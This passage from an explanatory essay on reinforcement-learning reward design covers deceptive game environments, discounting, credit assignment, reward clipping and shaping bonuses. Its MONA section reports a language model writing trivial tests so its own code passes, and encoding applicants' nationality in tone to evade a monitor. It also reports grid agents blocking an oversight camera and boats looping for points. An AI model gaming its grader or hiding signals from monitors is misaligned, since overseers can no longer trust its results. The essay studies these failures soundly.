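| 40 | 30 | 300 | 300 |
| 60 | 20 | 200 | 200 |

An agent that shortens its circuit from 30 moves to 10 loses half its score if the flowers' growth speeds up over time, but loses nothing if growth is steady. Both kinds of flower start at a value of 0 and end at 10, so a designer could not tell from those two values alone whether a shorter circuit would lower the score.

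Discounting does not explain why the agent fails to slow down again once its score falls. Suppose the discount factor is 0.99 and the agent stands beside an accelerating flower that has just become worth 1 point. Picking the flower now and its replacement ten moves later returns 1 + 0.99¹⁰, or about 1.90. Waiting ten moves and picking once returns 3 × 0.99¹⁰, or about 2.71, so waiting is better even with discounting.

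But to find this out, the agent has to leave the flower alone ten times in a row. If it waits with probability one half on each move, this happens about once in a thousand attempts. If training has reduced that probability to one tenth, it happens once in ten billion. Each early picking earns a point, which makes the agent more likely to pick early again. The A2C agents also learned from only five moves at a time and relied on their own estimates of later rewards, and those estimates reflected their hasty play.

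### Bad exploration or bad rewards?

A sceptic could say that these results have little to do with reward design. The designers wanted the best-scoring play in these games, and the agents missed it because they searched badly. Better algorithms would find it without any change to the point values.

Much of this is correct. The planners had very little time per move, and A2C had no special method for exploring. Bontrager and colleagues themselves wrote that newer learning algorithms might solve their games. But how much an agent needs to explore depends partly on the rewards, as the grid with pits in *Q-Learning Lab* shows. With the original penalty of 10 points for falling into a pit, the learning algorithm reliably found the eight-step route to the goal. When falling into a pit earned a reward of 5 instead, that route was still the best, but the same algorithm ended in a pit in all ten runs.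 The nearest pit was only four steps away, and falling in ended the episode before the agent could find the goal. The tool's developer at first mistook this for reward hacking.

Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Inflation*, tested a similar trap under more conditions. They used FrozenLake, a practice problem in which the player crosses a grid of slippery ice and sometimes slides in an unintended direction. Falling into a hole ends the episode. The researchers placed a goal worth 0.25 a five-square walk from the start and a goal worth 1.0 in the far corner, fourteen squares away. Reaching either goal also ended the episode, and nothing else earned a reward. They counted a run as trapped if the trained agent reached the small goal more often than the large one in 1,000 test episodes.

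The agent kept a table of the return it expected from each move in each square. Over two million steps of training, the share of moves it made at random fell from 100% to 1%, reaching 1% by the halfway point in one condition and only at the end in the other. With ordinary rewards, 6 of 32 runs got trapped under the faster schedule and none under the slower one. This supports the sceptic, since the researchers changed only the amount of exploration. It also suggests that the large goal was the better choice, even after discounting and the risk of holes.

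Lee and colleagues were mainly interested in their method, reward inflation, which multiplies all rewards by a factor that grows during training. This gives recent experience more weight. At any given moment the reward for the large goal is still four times the reward for the small one, so the best policy stays the same.

| Growth in rewards per 100,000 steps | Total growth over training | Trapped runs, faster schedule | Trapped runs, slower schedule |
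|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1× | 18.8% | 0% |
| 1% | 1.2× | 15.6% | 0% |
| 5% | 2.7× | 31.2% | 0% |
| 10% | 6.7× | 28.1% | 0% |
| 50% | about 3,300× | 93.8% | 59.4% |
| 100% | about 1,000,000× | 100% | 96.9% |

At the highest rate, nearly every run ended up trapped, even with twice as long to explore, probably because the agent's estimate of the large goal went out of date. When rewards double every 100,000 steps, the small goal gives as much reward after 200,000 steps as the large goal did at the start. If the agent hasn't returned to the large goal since then, its old estimate for that goal is no higher than the reward it now gets nearby. At 10% growth per 100,000 steps, the small goal would need about 1.45 million steps to reach that level, which is most of the training run.

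The experiment is limited because designers are unlikely to multiply rewards by a million, and the results for growth rates from 0 to 10% differ by only a few runs out of 32, which could easily be chance. Still, on the ordinary map, which has only one goal, the same 100% growth that trapped every run under the faster schedule raised the success rate from 47.8% to 58.5%. A designer who tested the method only on that map would have had good reason to adopt it.

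The sceptic is right that the agents fail to find the best play, and that the points match what the designer wants. But this doesn't mean the designer can leave everything to the algorithm. In both experiments, the researchers changed the rewards while keeping the algorithm and the best policy the same, and the agents went from mostly learning successfully to almost always failing.

### Language models in similar situations

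Language models bring knowledge to these games that the agents of 2018 and 2019 lacked. In *GVGAI-LLM*, Li, Lin and colleagues (2025) ran GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, on 118 games from the same collection, including the deceptive ones. The model received a text map of the level, a plain-language description of the rules and some advice on strategy, but no record of its earlier moves. It won about 10% of its games overall.

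The model did much better than that on most of the deceptive games, winning every game of DeceptiZelda and Flower, 80% of its games of Butterflies and 60% of its games of DeceptiCoins. But Li and colleagues reported wins and a composite score instead of points, and a player can win these games while missing most of the points. In DeceptiZelda, for example, a player can win by leaving through either exit. The model probably took the safe one, since it never won ordinary *Zelda*, an action-adventure game in the same collection. In WaferThinMints, it won no games on the standard version and every game on a variant. If that variant is the one with an exit, the model could have won by walking straight out.

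The most informative result is from SisterSaviour, where killing hostages loses the game. The model won half of its games, compared with about 4% for the planners, but it played at most ten games and was given the rules in words.

Li and colleagues tested stronger models on six other games, none of them from the deceptive set. Gemini 3 Flash won 76% of its games in *Zelda* and 96% in *Escape*, compared with 0% and 4% for GPT-4o-mini. The older model's results are therefore a poor guide to how current models would perform. There appear to be no published point scores for any language model on the deceptive games, and no results of any kind for the strongest models of 2026.

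*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) looked for the same weaknesses in a simpler task. It gave Google's Gemma 2 models fifty presses to earn as much as possible from a row of buttons with different average payouts. With ten buttons, the smallest model tried four on average, and the two larger ones tried six or seven. The models tried hardly any new buttons after the first ten presses. If the best button is equally likely to be any of the ten, a model that tries 6.5 on average never presses it in about a third of its games. With twenty buttons, even the largest models left 55% untried.

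Schmied and colleagues found that the models' written reasoning about the task was correct 87% of the time. After correct reasoning, however, the models chose the greedy action 64% of the time, pressing the best button they had found so far. Reinforcement learning on their own reasoning made the models explore more, but still not enough.

This seems to conflict with the boat race in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, where training left the models moving back and forth over a single tile. That earned them a reward of about 22 but almost nothing on a hidden measure of real progress. Completing laps would have scored about 50 on that measure. The difference may arise because a model can try an unfamiliar button with a single press but learns what a lap is worth only after a long series of correct moves, as the A2C agents did on the large level of DeceptiCoins.

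Language models also show something close to the smoothness trap. In HillSearch, a task from *Failing to Explore* (2026), a model has a limited number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden landscape. Models often settled early on a hill that was not the highest and used most of their remaining queries nearby. Across all the tasks in the paper, simple programs that first explored and then exploited what they had found did consistently better than the models. The detailed analysis of this behaviour comes from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, so it does not show whether the largest models do the same.

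Bontrager and colleagues compared Flower to the Stanford marshmallow experiments, in which a young child could eat one treat now or wait and receive two. *Delay-of-Gratification as a Multi-Agent Survival Micro-benchmark for Long-Horizon LLMs* (2026) turns this into a test for groups of language-model agents, which have to keep waiting minute by minute. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) describes each step as a choice between a smaller reward now and a guaranteed larger one later. It also varies the personality that the prompt assigns to the agent and how much the agent is exposed to others. An agent in this test knows from the start that waiting brings a larger reward and only has to keep waiting. The A2C agents in Flower were not given this information, and could learn the value of a full-grown flower only by leaving one alone long enough for it to grow.

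## Investments and other delayed returns: discounting and credit assignment

An agent in Invest, another of the deceptive games, has to give up points to get a larger reward later, whereas in Flower it only has to wait. The player starts with no points, collects a few coins, and can then hand points to three bankers by walking onto them. Each banker disappears with the points and later returns them with a profit. The player wins when the time limit expires, so the score is the only measure of how well they invested. Bontrager and colleagues used the following investment terms, where a tick is one step of the game.

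| Banker | Cost | Payout | Delay in ticks | Profit | Profit per tick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 3 | 5 | 30 | 2 | 0.07 |
| Red | 7 | 15 | 60 | 8 | 0.13 |
| Blue | 5 | 10 | 90 | 5 | 0.06 |

The best strategy is to invest with all three as often as possible.

In the original version, Green returned 8 points instead of 5, the payouts came at random times, and a player whose score fell below zero lost. Anderson and colleagues counted a run as rational if the planner invested any amount without losing, and 124 of 360 runs passed. That count may not be very reliable, because the second set of results was supposed to add ten runs to the first ten, and the reported numbers make that impossible. The planner IceLab succeeded in all of its first ten runs but is listed with only 2 successes in 20, while SJA86 went from none in ten to 16 in 20.

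### When an investment pays

Suppose an investment costs C points now and returns P points after d ticks. It adds −C + γ^d·P to the agent's return, so it is worth making when

γ^d · P > C, or γ > (C/P)^(1/d).

The threshold is (3/5)^(1/30), or about 0.983, for Green, about 0.987 for Red and about 0.992 for Blue. The table shows how much one investment adds to the return, counted from the moment of payment.

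| Discount factor γ | Green | Red | Blue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +2.00 | +8.00 | +5.00 |
| 0.995 | +1.30 | +4.10 | +1.37 |
| 0.99 | +0.70 | +1.21 | −0.95 |
| 0.985 | +0.18 | −0.94 | −2.43 |
| 0.98 | −0.27 | −2.54 | −3.38 |

At γ = 0.99, a common setting, every investment with Blue raises the score by 5 points but lowers the agent's discounted return by almost 1. As with the trap in Vault at a low γ, an agent that refuses Blue is maximising its return, and more training would only make it refuse more reliably. The reward is misspecified even though the point values are correct, because the discount factor is also part of the objective.

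The designer could correct this in several ways. Blue becomes worthwhile at γ = 0.99 if the payout rises from 10 to 13 points, or if the delay falls from 90 ticks to 68. Raising γ to 0.995 also works. (The banker in Vault, who turns 3 points into 8 after twenty moves, is worth using at any γ above about 0.952, so a designer who never thought about discounting would probably get away with it there.)

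A discount factor of 0.99 can be read as making the agent value later points as if the game had a 1% chance of ending on every tick. That may be sensible in a game where many piranhas could end play early. In Invest, though, the time limit is fixed, and the agent can lose only the payouts due after it.

Random delays, as in the 2018 version, do not in themselves deter an agent that discounts future rewards. If the 2019 version's Green banker returned immediately half the time and after 60 ticks otherwise, the average delay would still be 30 ticks. At γ = 0.99, however, the expected payout would be worth 3.87 points instead of 3.70, because paying early adds more value than paying late removes. Random timing would make it harder, though, for the agent to learn which action led to the payout.

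### What the trained agents did

Bontrager and colleagues trained five A2C agents on Invest, with the same set-up as for Flower. At first the agents moved at random and got a fairly high score by bumping into all three bankers. Then they learned to avoid the immediate loss of points, and their scores fell. They stopped investing with Blue first, then Red, then Green. Later they started investing again, but only with Green.

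In their final routine, an agent collected the coins, invested with Green, ran to a far corner on the right and waited. When Green reappeared, the agent ran back, invested again and returned to its corner. Standing next to the banker would have been quicker. If the walk takes up to 30 moves each way, a cycle lasts up to 60 ticks instead of just over 30, so the agent may have lost up to half of its potential income from Green.

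The agents averaged 69.6 points, compared with 190.12 for the best planner, Return42. They did much better than the other five planners, the best of which, aStar, scored 17.53. A planner that simulates only a few moves ahead will simulate the payment but not the payout.

The order in which the agents dropped the bankers matches the order of the thresholds, which suggests that discounting was responsible. Bontrager and colleagues do not make this argument, and it depends on the discount factor, which they do not report. They report using the default settings of OpenAI's Baselines, a public set of learning algorithms. The default discount factor is 0.99 in a copy of that code on Hugging Face and in Stable Baselines, a library based on it. Torrado, Bontrager and colleagues (2018), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for General Video Game AI*, had also kept most of the defaults when they first ran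 A2C on games from this collection.

The copied code has a learning rate that starts at 0.0007 and shrinks during training, whereas the 2019 paper gives a constant 0.007. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (Justesen, Khalifa and colleagues, 2018), a study with several of the same researchers, also gives 0.007. Either the team changed some defaults or it repeated a misprint, so a discount factor of 0.99 is likely but not certain.

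If γ was 0.99, discounting explains why the agents lost interest in Blue, but not why they permanently abandoned Red, which would then have been the most valuable of the three investments. For Green to be the only worthwhile investment, γ would have to be between about 0.983 and 0.987. The size of the immediate loss does not explain the order in which the agents abandoned the investments either, since Red has the largest loss and would have been abandoned first. The remaining difference between the bankers is the delay, which can cause trouble even when an investment is worthwhile after discounting.

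### How credit reaches the move that earned it

The agent makes about thirty moves after the payment before Green's 5 points arrive, but only the payment caused the reward. Working out which earlier action caused a later reward is called credit assignment. An algorithm that learns from the return of a whole episode gives the investment and every step of the walk equal credit. Over many episodes, the credit for irrelevant moves should average out, because they are as common in bad episodes as in good ones, but this can take a very long time.

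A2C does not wait for the end. It looks at five moves at a time, adds up their rewards, and adds its own estimate of what will follow. For the move that pays Green, this gives

−3 + 0 + 0 + 0 + 0 + γ⁵·V,

where V is the agent's estimate of the return from the situation five moves later. Unless V is at least 3.15 points higher than it would have been without the investment (with γ at 0.99), the payment looks like a mistake. The estimate has to improve in stages:

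1. The agent invests, sees a loss of 3 points, and becomes less likely to invest.
2. The payout arrives. The agent raises its estimates for the situations in the last five moves before it.
3. On a later investment, those higher estimates raise the ones for the five moves before that.
4. This continues until the higher estimates reach the payment itself.

With five moves per stage, Green needs about six stages, Red twelve and Blue eighteen. These figures are rough because a neural network that changes its estimate for one screen also changes it for similar screens. The agent must invest again at each stage, and until the last stage, each investment makes it less likely to do so. Blue needs the most stages, so the agent is most likely to give up on it before completing them. This process predicts the same order as the thresholds, and it also explains why agents might give up a profitable banker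 such as Red.

It may also explain the corner. The agent can see that Green is missing, but the screen does not show for how long. An agent standing still would see much the same picture five ticks after paying as it would after twenty-five, so it could learn only one estimate for both. Walking across the level makes the pictures differ. Bontrager and colleagues noticed that the walk to the corner took as long as the payout took to arrive, and they suggest that the agent was using its own movement to predict the reward. They think that on a larger board the agents might have learned to invest with the other bankers too.

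They also offer a less flattering explanation, which gave the paper its title. In 1948, the psychologist B. F. Skinner fed pigeons automatically, regardless of what they did. Some developed elaborate movements, as though these brought the food. Similarly, an agent may have wandered into a corner by chance just before Green returned, and then kept going there. When the researchers repeated the training, the agent again picked a waiting place, but a different one. Both explanations could be true, since a habit could begin by accident and persist because it helps the agent tell the time. Adding a countdown to the screen would be a good test. If the agents then stopped going to their waiting places, they had probably been using them to tell the time.

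Other experiments confirm that delay sometimes makes learning harder. In *Superman*, one of the games that Torrado and colleagues tested, the player gets nothing for capturing a villain and a point for delivering him to jail. The agents occasionally found a good sequence of actions by chance but could not repeat it. The game also has many randomly moving characters, so the delay may not be the main cause of the difficulty.

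In *Synthetic POMDPs to Challenge Memory-Augmented RL*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of delay by delivering each reward in existing tasks a fixed number of steps late. In one task, where the agent sees a random number and has to name the interval it falls in, performance got worse as the delay grew. In CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, performance did not decline steadily. They suggest that delays may do less harm in continuous control tasks like this one. Networks with a memory did no better than networks without one.

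In theory, the delay in these tasks doesn't change the best policy, because it affects all rewards equally. Invest is harder for the agent because the cost is immediate and only the payout is delayed. This kind of delay can change which policy is best and also make it harder to find.

### Clipped rewards

Reward clipping may also explain the agents' behaviour, which would change the interpretation of the whole study. Programs that train agents on Atari games often replace every positive reward with +1 and every negative one with −1, so that researchers can use the same learning settings for games with very different scores. Clipping is the default in Hugging Face's *atari wrappers*, from the same copy of OpenAI's code, and in Stable Baselines3's *Atari Wrappers*.

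With clipping, every banker takes 1 and returns 1 later, so an agent that invests can at best break even, and only without discounting. Clipping can also change which choice is best in other games. The next table shows this without discounting and with each reward arriving on a separate tick. The flower in it is the one from the previous section whose growth speeds up.

| Game | Behaviour | Points | Clipped reward |
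|---|---|---|---|
| SisterSaviour | Kill all three hostages | 6 | 3 |
| SisterSaviour | Rescue all three, defeat the scorpion | 17 | 4 |
| DeceptiZelda, level 1 | Take the key and the nearby door | 2 | 2 |
| DeceptiZelda, level 1 | Take the exit beyond the spiders, without fighting any | 10 | 1 |
| WaferThinMints (2019) | Eat nine mints and survive | 9 | 9 |
| WaferThinMints (2019) | Eat nine mints, then a fatal tenth | −11 | 8 |
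| Flower, 1,200 moves | Pick every 10 moves | 120 | 120 |
| Flower, 1,200 moves | Pick every 40 moves | 300 | 30 |
| Invest | Invest once with Green | 2 | 0 |

Clipping sometimes helps. With clipped rewards, killing a hostage in SisterSaviour would no longer earn more than rescuing one. In DeceptiZelda and Flower, however, the play with the highest unclipped score becomes the worse choice.

*Ms. Pac-Man* is the best-known example. A pellet is worth 10 points and a ghost between 200 and 1,600, but with clipping they all count as 1. Agents trained this way ate pellets and did not chase ghosts. Their designers wanted high scores, but clipping, a technical convenience, had given the agents a different objective. In 2016, researchers at DeepMind introduced a method called Pop-Art, which keeps the original rewards and continually rescales the values the network predicts. Agents trained with Pop-Art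 and unclipped rewards did chase the ghosts.

Bontrager and colleagues do not say whether they clipped rewards, but clipping is plausible because they say they used the set-up developed for Atari games, apart from details such as frame skipping. Clipping would also explain two of their results well. In Flower, it would encourage the hurried circuit that the agents ran. In WaferThinMints, if the agents ate nine mints in every game and died in 76% of them, their average clipped reward would have been about 8.2 out of a possible 9, even though their average score was below zero.

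The result in Invest is evidence against clipping. With clipping and γ at 0.99, an investment would lose 0.60 with Blue, 0.45 with Red and 0.26 with Green. These losses fit the order in which the agents gave up the bankers, but the agents would then have had no reason to return to Green, which they did in all five runs. Their return is hard to reconcile with clipping, so it is stronger evidence than their behaviour in Flower and WaferThinMints, which has other explanations. Still, the researchers did not report enough to establish the discount factor or whether rewards were clipped.

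If the rewards were unclipped, the agents in Flower missed the best play, as the paper concludes. If the rewards were clipped, the agents may have found the best play for the rewards they received, and the fault was in the training program.

### Moving the reward back to its cause

Learning is slow when a reward comes long after the action that led to it, so researchers have looked for ways to reward the agent sooner. A designer can add points for intermediate steps by hand. Credit-assignment methods try to provide earlier rewards automatically, by learning from past episodes which moves led to the reward.

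RUDDER is one of the standard methods. Selvakumar (2026), in *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking*, explains it as follows. A second network reads an episode step by step and, after each step, predicts the total reward for the whole episode. The agent then receives the change in that prediction as its reward:

new reward at step t = prediction after step t − prediction after step t − 1.

In Invest, suppose the network has learned that paying Green always leads to a profit of 2. Its prediction rises by 2 when the agent pays and does not change when the money arrives, because the prediction already included that money. The agent gets +2 at once instead of −3 now and +5 after 30 ticks. The changes in prediction add up to the final prediction, so the total for the episode stays the same if that prediction is accurate.

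This also changes what the agent optimises. Blue's profit of 5 would arrive immediately and undiscounted, so an agent with γ at 0.99 would now have a good reason to invest with Blue. That is an improvement for a designer who cares about the score. But the method depends on the predictor having learned that paying leads to profit. Until it has, its prediction will change only when the money arrives, and the reward will stay where it was.

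Two other methods identify which earlier moments led to a delayed reward. Temporal value transport, proposed by DeepMind researchers in 2018, gives the agent a memory of earlier moments. When the agent recalls one, the algorithm adds some of the value the agent now expects to the reward for that moment. Synthetic returns, from 2021, trains a model to predict each reward as a sum of contributions from earlier situations. The agent then gets a bonus for reaching situations that usually contribute to a later reward.

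Hindsight credit assignment compares how likely an action was beforehand with how likely it looks once the outcome is known. In Invest, it should give no credit to the walk to the corner. Green returns wherever the player goes, so you can't tell from the money's arrival which way the player walked after paying.

Selvakumar's own method tries to identify the important decisions directly. While the agent plays, the program counts how often each part of the situation changes after each action. A part that changes at every step, whatever the agent does, is a clock. If how often a part changes depends on the action, the agent controls that part. The program records the steps where changes to the controlled parts begin and gives credit only to those steps.

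In a test where one decision about repairing a watch determined the reward 50 steps later, the method needed an average of 1,532 episodes over 20 runs to choose correctly about 95% of the time, compared with 3,327 for RUDDER, also over 20 runs. One run of the new method took 7,757 episodes. The other nineteen averaged about 1,205, barely more than the fastest run's 1,196, so the method was very consistent apart from one very slow run. The task also suited it, since there was only one decision to find. In Invest, every step changes the player's position, so a test for what the agent controls would flag the walk as well as the payment. The program would then have to rely on its records of average returns to distinguish them.

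Language models have a similar problem, but their situations are too varied for such counting. A model may make dozens of tool calls to complete a task, and only a few of them change anything, but a common training method gives them all the same credit. The model attempts the task several times, and the program compares the reward for each attempt with the average reward for the others. If one attempt succeeds with a reward of 1 and three fail with a reward of 0, everything the model wrote in the successful attempt gets a credit of +1, including pointless searches, and everything in the failed attempts gets −1/3, including good decisions.

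Selvakumar adapted his method to this setting by treating tool calls that change something as the important moments, and combining the credit for them with the usual credit. He trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model, on AppWorld, a collection of everyday tasks in simulated apps. His method's success rate was 45.8%, compared with 35.4% for the standard method. Nearly all the gain came from medium-difficulty tasks, where the rate rose from 18.8% to 50%. He ran each method only once, so chance could explain much of the difference, and he presents the result as a demonstration rather than confirmation.

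Selvakumar notes that a reward based only on the final outcome becomes less informative as tasks get longer, and cites a survey that lists 47 credit-assignment methods for language models. SPA-RL trains an estimator of how much progress each step makes. G2PO combines many attempts into one map of situations to find which transitions bring the agent closer to success.

### Does a longer horizon always help the designer?

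In the examples so far, looking further ahead has only helped. A higher γ makes Blue worthwhile, better credit assignment makes investments easier to learn, and in SisterSaviour a patient agent rescues the hostages while an impatient one kills them. But these examples don't show that designers should always make their agents as far-sighted as they can.

But in each of these games, the designer wants the agent to get the highest score. If the reward is misspecified, an agent can also invest in exploiting it. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) call this multi-step reward hacking, an undesired strategy that earns a high return through at least two steps, none of which would be enough alone. Their method shortens the agent's horizon to prevent this.

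MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent learns to choose each action for its immediate reward only, as if γ were zero. To keep it from being useless at long tasks, an overseer adds a second reward for how helpful the action seems likely to be later. The agent therefore maximises

immediate reward + the overseer's approval

one step at a time. In Invest, a purely short-sighted agent would see Green as a loss of 3 and never pay. If the overseer understands what Green does and gives 5 points of approval for the payment, the agent gains 2 and invests. The difference from RUDDER is where the foresight comes from. RUDDER learns from what happened in past episodes, so it would reward the first step of any strategy that ended in a high return, including a dishonest one. With MONA, a first step earns approval only if the overseer can see the point of it.

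Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments, using the same rewards for both. In one, Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, wrote tests for a programming problem and then a program that had to pass them. An automatic grader checked that the tests were correct but not that they covered the problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, such as ones that all had the same answer, and then programs that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but it did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but wrote better programs. Both models tried writing easy tests and exploiting them during training, but only ordinary training credited those tests with the later reward they made possible.

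In another environment, the model rewrote each loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it based on the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. By design, nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow did so only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and rarely set off the monitor. Swapping only the nationalities sharply reduced its performance, which shows that it was using them. The MONA model's decisions did not depend on nationality, and it scored about as well as is possible without that information.

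The third environment, Camera Dropbox, is a small grid game that shows the effect of the horizon directly. The agent earns 1 point for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per move. The designers want only one box delivered, so a camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in. But there are two boxes, and an agent can push one in front of the camera, deliver the other unseen, and then deliver the first as well. Without discounting, the second point offsets the penalty for up to 100 extra moves.

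Agents with a short horizon and good approval delivered one box. As the horizon grew, they began to block the camera. When the researchers added noise to the approval to imitate a poor overseer, the agents with the shortest horizons often failed at the task, and those with somewhat longer horizons did better. Even with a lot of noise, the agent still did the job well without cheating at some horizon.

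These results are good evidence that a long horizon can make a bad reward worse, but weaker evidence of how often it does. Farquhar and colleagues built the environments to make the hack possible, and the two with language models had only two steps. In another environment, which they left out of the main results, two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions and could have earned more by taking turns to win at a tiny price. The agents trained with ordinary reinforcement learning discovered several ways to collude but settled on honest bidding, as the MONA agents did. The researchers suspect that the training set-up caused this.

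A longer horizon does not guarantee a higher return. Farquhar and colleagues give a three-step example in which an agent that considers one reward gets 91 points and an agent that considers two gets −91. Rewards of 1, −10 and 100 on one path and 0, 9 and −100 on the other would produce this pattern. The first agent compares 1 with 0 and happens to choose the better path, while the second compares two-step totals of −9 and 9 and chooses the worse one. Only an agent that considers all three steps is guaranteed to get the best result.

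MONA also stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. In a variant of the loan task, the researchers let an untrained copy of the model make the decision and used the result as approval for the summary. The hidden signals came back because the copy responded to the tone of the text without being told to. A designer might well choose this kind of approval, since it seems more objective than an overseer's opinion.

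MONA limits the agent's foresight to that of its overseer. If the overseer's approval is perfect, MONA finds the best policy, and if the approval reflects an imperfect expert's judgement, the agent should do at least as well as the expert. But the agent will not learn a strategy that works for reasons the overseer cannot see. Farquhar and colleagues say that AlphaGo's Move 37 would have been difficult or impossible to learn this way, because its value surprised even top players. Missing such a move would be a loss with no offsetting benefit in Go, where the reward is exactly what the designers want.

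MONA also does not prevent cheating within a single step. In the programming task, the model could still write a program that just lists the expected answers to its tests. For the systems of early 2025, Farquhar and colleagues recommended monitoring for reward hacking and correcting the reward. They thought MONA might already be worth its drawbacks in special cases, where a developer cannot tolerate even rare hidden failures and does not trust the monitor to catch them.

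## Points for intermediate steps: targets destroyed, damage dealt, progress made

When the payoff comes late, a designer can also add points for steps that usually lead to it, such as hitting a target, damaging an enemy or getting closer to the exit. These extra points are called shaping rewards, and the agent may pursue them instead of the goal. The best-known example is a boat race.

### Bonuses the agent can collect again

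OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, 2016) describes an agent trained on the game *CoastRunners*. Most people think the aim is to finish the race quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But players score by hitting targets along the route and get no points for progress around the course. The researchers assumed that the score would reflect how well a boat raced, so they included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

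The agent found an isolated lagoon with three targets that reappear some time after a boat knocks them over. It steered in a large circle and timed its turns to hit each target just as it came back. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way along the track, yet it scored about 20% more on average than human players. A boat that completes the course in the normal way cannot score as much. This was therefore specification gaming, and more training would not have sent the boat back to the race. (Clark and Amodei thought that a very small amount of human feedback might have.)

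In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) rebuilt the problem as a tiny track on a grid. Every move loses 1 point, and entering a tile marked with an arrow earns 3 points if the boat is going clockwise. An episode lasts 100 moves. A boat that steps back and forth over one arrow enters it on every second move, so it earns 50 × 3 − 100 = 50 points. Driving around the track earns the same. The researchers measured the intended behaviour separately, as clockwise progress minus anticlockwise progress, and did not give the agents this measure. Both learning algorithms they tested went back and forth instead of completing laps, probably because the rewards are equal and a routine of two moves is easier to discover than a whole lap.

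Points for damage caused a similar problem in experiments that Dharna and colleagues describe, which used small battles in the war game *StarCraft II*. The designers rewarded a team of agents for reducing the enemy's hit points or shield points. One enemy race, the Protoss, has units whose shields recover over time. Mikayel Samvelyan, one of the designers, recalls that the agents passed up chances to destroy these units, let the shields recover and then damaged them again. Suppose a unit has 80 hit points and 80 shield points. Destroying it earns the agents 160 points once, but each time its shields recover, they can earn another 80.

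Agents that the team trained without shaping rewards still found a loophole. They learned to leave the area in which they controlled their units, and the game's built-in program then took over and fought the battle quite competently.

The evidence from NetHack, a text-based dungeon game, is more mixed. The player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of about fifty levels and return to the surface. An untrained agent would almost never do this, so researchers commonly train agents on the game's score, which rises when the player kills monsters, collects gold and descends levels. Dharna and colleagues write that many high-scoring agents in a 2021 competition learned to stay on early levels and kill monsters there.

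But learning was probably not the main cause. According to *Playing NetHack with LLMs* (2024), the top agents were all symbolic programs, not learned ones. The winner stayed on the first dungeon level until it had reached experience level 8, then descended quickly. The trained agents in *The NetHack Learning Environment* (2020), which received the score as their reward, did descend. Those playing as monks, one of the game's character types, reached dungeon level 5.4 on average under the better of two training methods.

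Still, the competition's scoring influenced its entrants. *Insights From the NeurIPS 2021 NetHack Challenge* (2022), the organisers' report, mentions agents that were deliberately confined to the top levels and others that ended their games early once they had passed a certain score. If programmers wrote these rules by hand, they were responding to the score much as a learning agent would. The winner's median score was 5,300, only just above a beginner's. Researchers still train agents on the game's score. *Up and Down the Abstraction Ladder* (2026) uses the change in score as the reward but reports a separate measure of progress, because a higher score does not always bring the player closer to winning.

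A commercial developer had the same problem. In *Reinforcement Learning Agents for Ubisoft's Roller Champions* (2020), Iskander, Alonso and colleagues trained agents for a skating game between two teams of three. A team must carry the ball through a series of checkpoints before it may shoot at the goal. The agents received a reward of 2 for each point scored and 0.05 times a checkpoint's number for passing it. To encourage skaters to use the arena walls, the developers added a bonus for the player with the ball that increased with height on the wall, up to 0.003. The agents quickly unlearned scoring and skated on the walls instead. A bonus for passing the ball failed in the same way.

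The paper does not report the discount factor γ or how often the bonus arrived, and whether wall skating was the best play for points depends on both. With γ at 0.99 per decision, skating on the wall forever would return at most 0.003/(1 − 0.99) = 0.3 if the bonus arrived once per decision. A trained team scores in about 15 seconds, or some 50 decisions at the game engine's default speed, so a goal is worth about 1.2 after discounting, and the agents would have missed the better play. But each decision covers 15 updates of the game's physics, and if the bonus arrived at every update, wall skating would return up to 4.5 and beat scoring.

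The bonus was also unnecessary. Agents that received points only for checkpoints and goals, with matching penalties when the other team earned those points, learned by themselves to pass the ball and to skate on the walls to avoid opponents.

In all these games, the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly without getting closer to the goal. A bonus of b that is available now and again every L moves adds up to

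b + γ^L·b + γ^(2L)·b + … = b/(1 − γ^L).

With γ at 0.99, collecting a bonus every two moves indefinitely is worth about 50 times as much as a single bonus, and collecting one every ten moves about 10 times as much. Reaching the goal often ends the episode and stops the bonuses, as scoring did in *Roller Champions*. Dharna and colleagues point out that rewarding a player for collecting items is a reasonable way to guide the player along a path, but becomes a trap if the items reappear.

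Making each bonus available only once does not always solve this. Whidden's *Pokémon Red* agent received a reward for every screen that differed enough from those it had already seen. It left the first building and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and passers-by kept producing new screens. Whidden corrected this by requiring a larger difference between screens. Even a true one-time bonus can lead the agent away from the goal. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), which studies rewards written by language models, notes that a bonus for reaching a milestone cannot pile up but can still change which course of play is best. In the 60-move version of Vault, each coin disappears when the player takes it, but the best-scoring play still leaves the hostage behind.

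### Bonuses the agent has to give back

Researchers had already seen this problem in the 1990s. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes one experiment in which an agent steering a bicycle received a reward for getting closer to its destination. It learned to circle the destination, collecting the reward whenever it approached. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) describe a soccer robot that gets points for touching the ball and may prefer touching it to scoring goals.

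Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, traced known failures of this kind to the form of the bonus and found a form that avoids them. The designer gives each state a number φ(s), called its potential, which is usually higher nearer the goal. For a move from state s to state s′, the agent receives the bonus

F = γ·φ(s′) − φ(s)

in addition to its ordinary reward. Moving to a state with a higher potential earns a bonus, and moving back costs the agent about the same amount.

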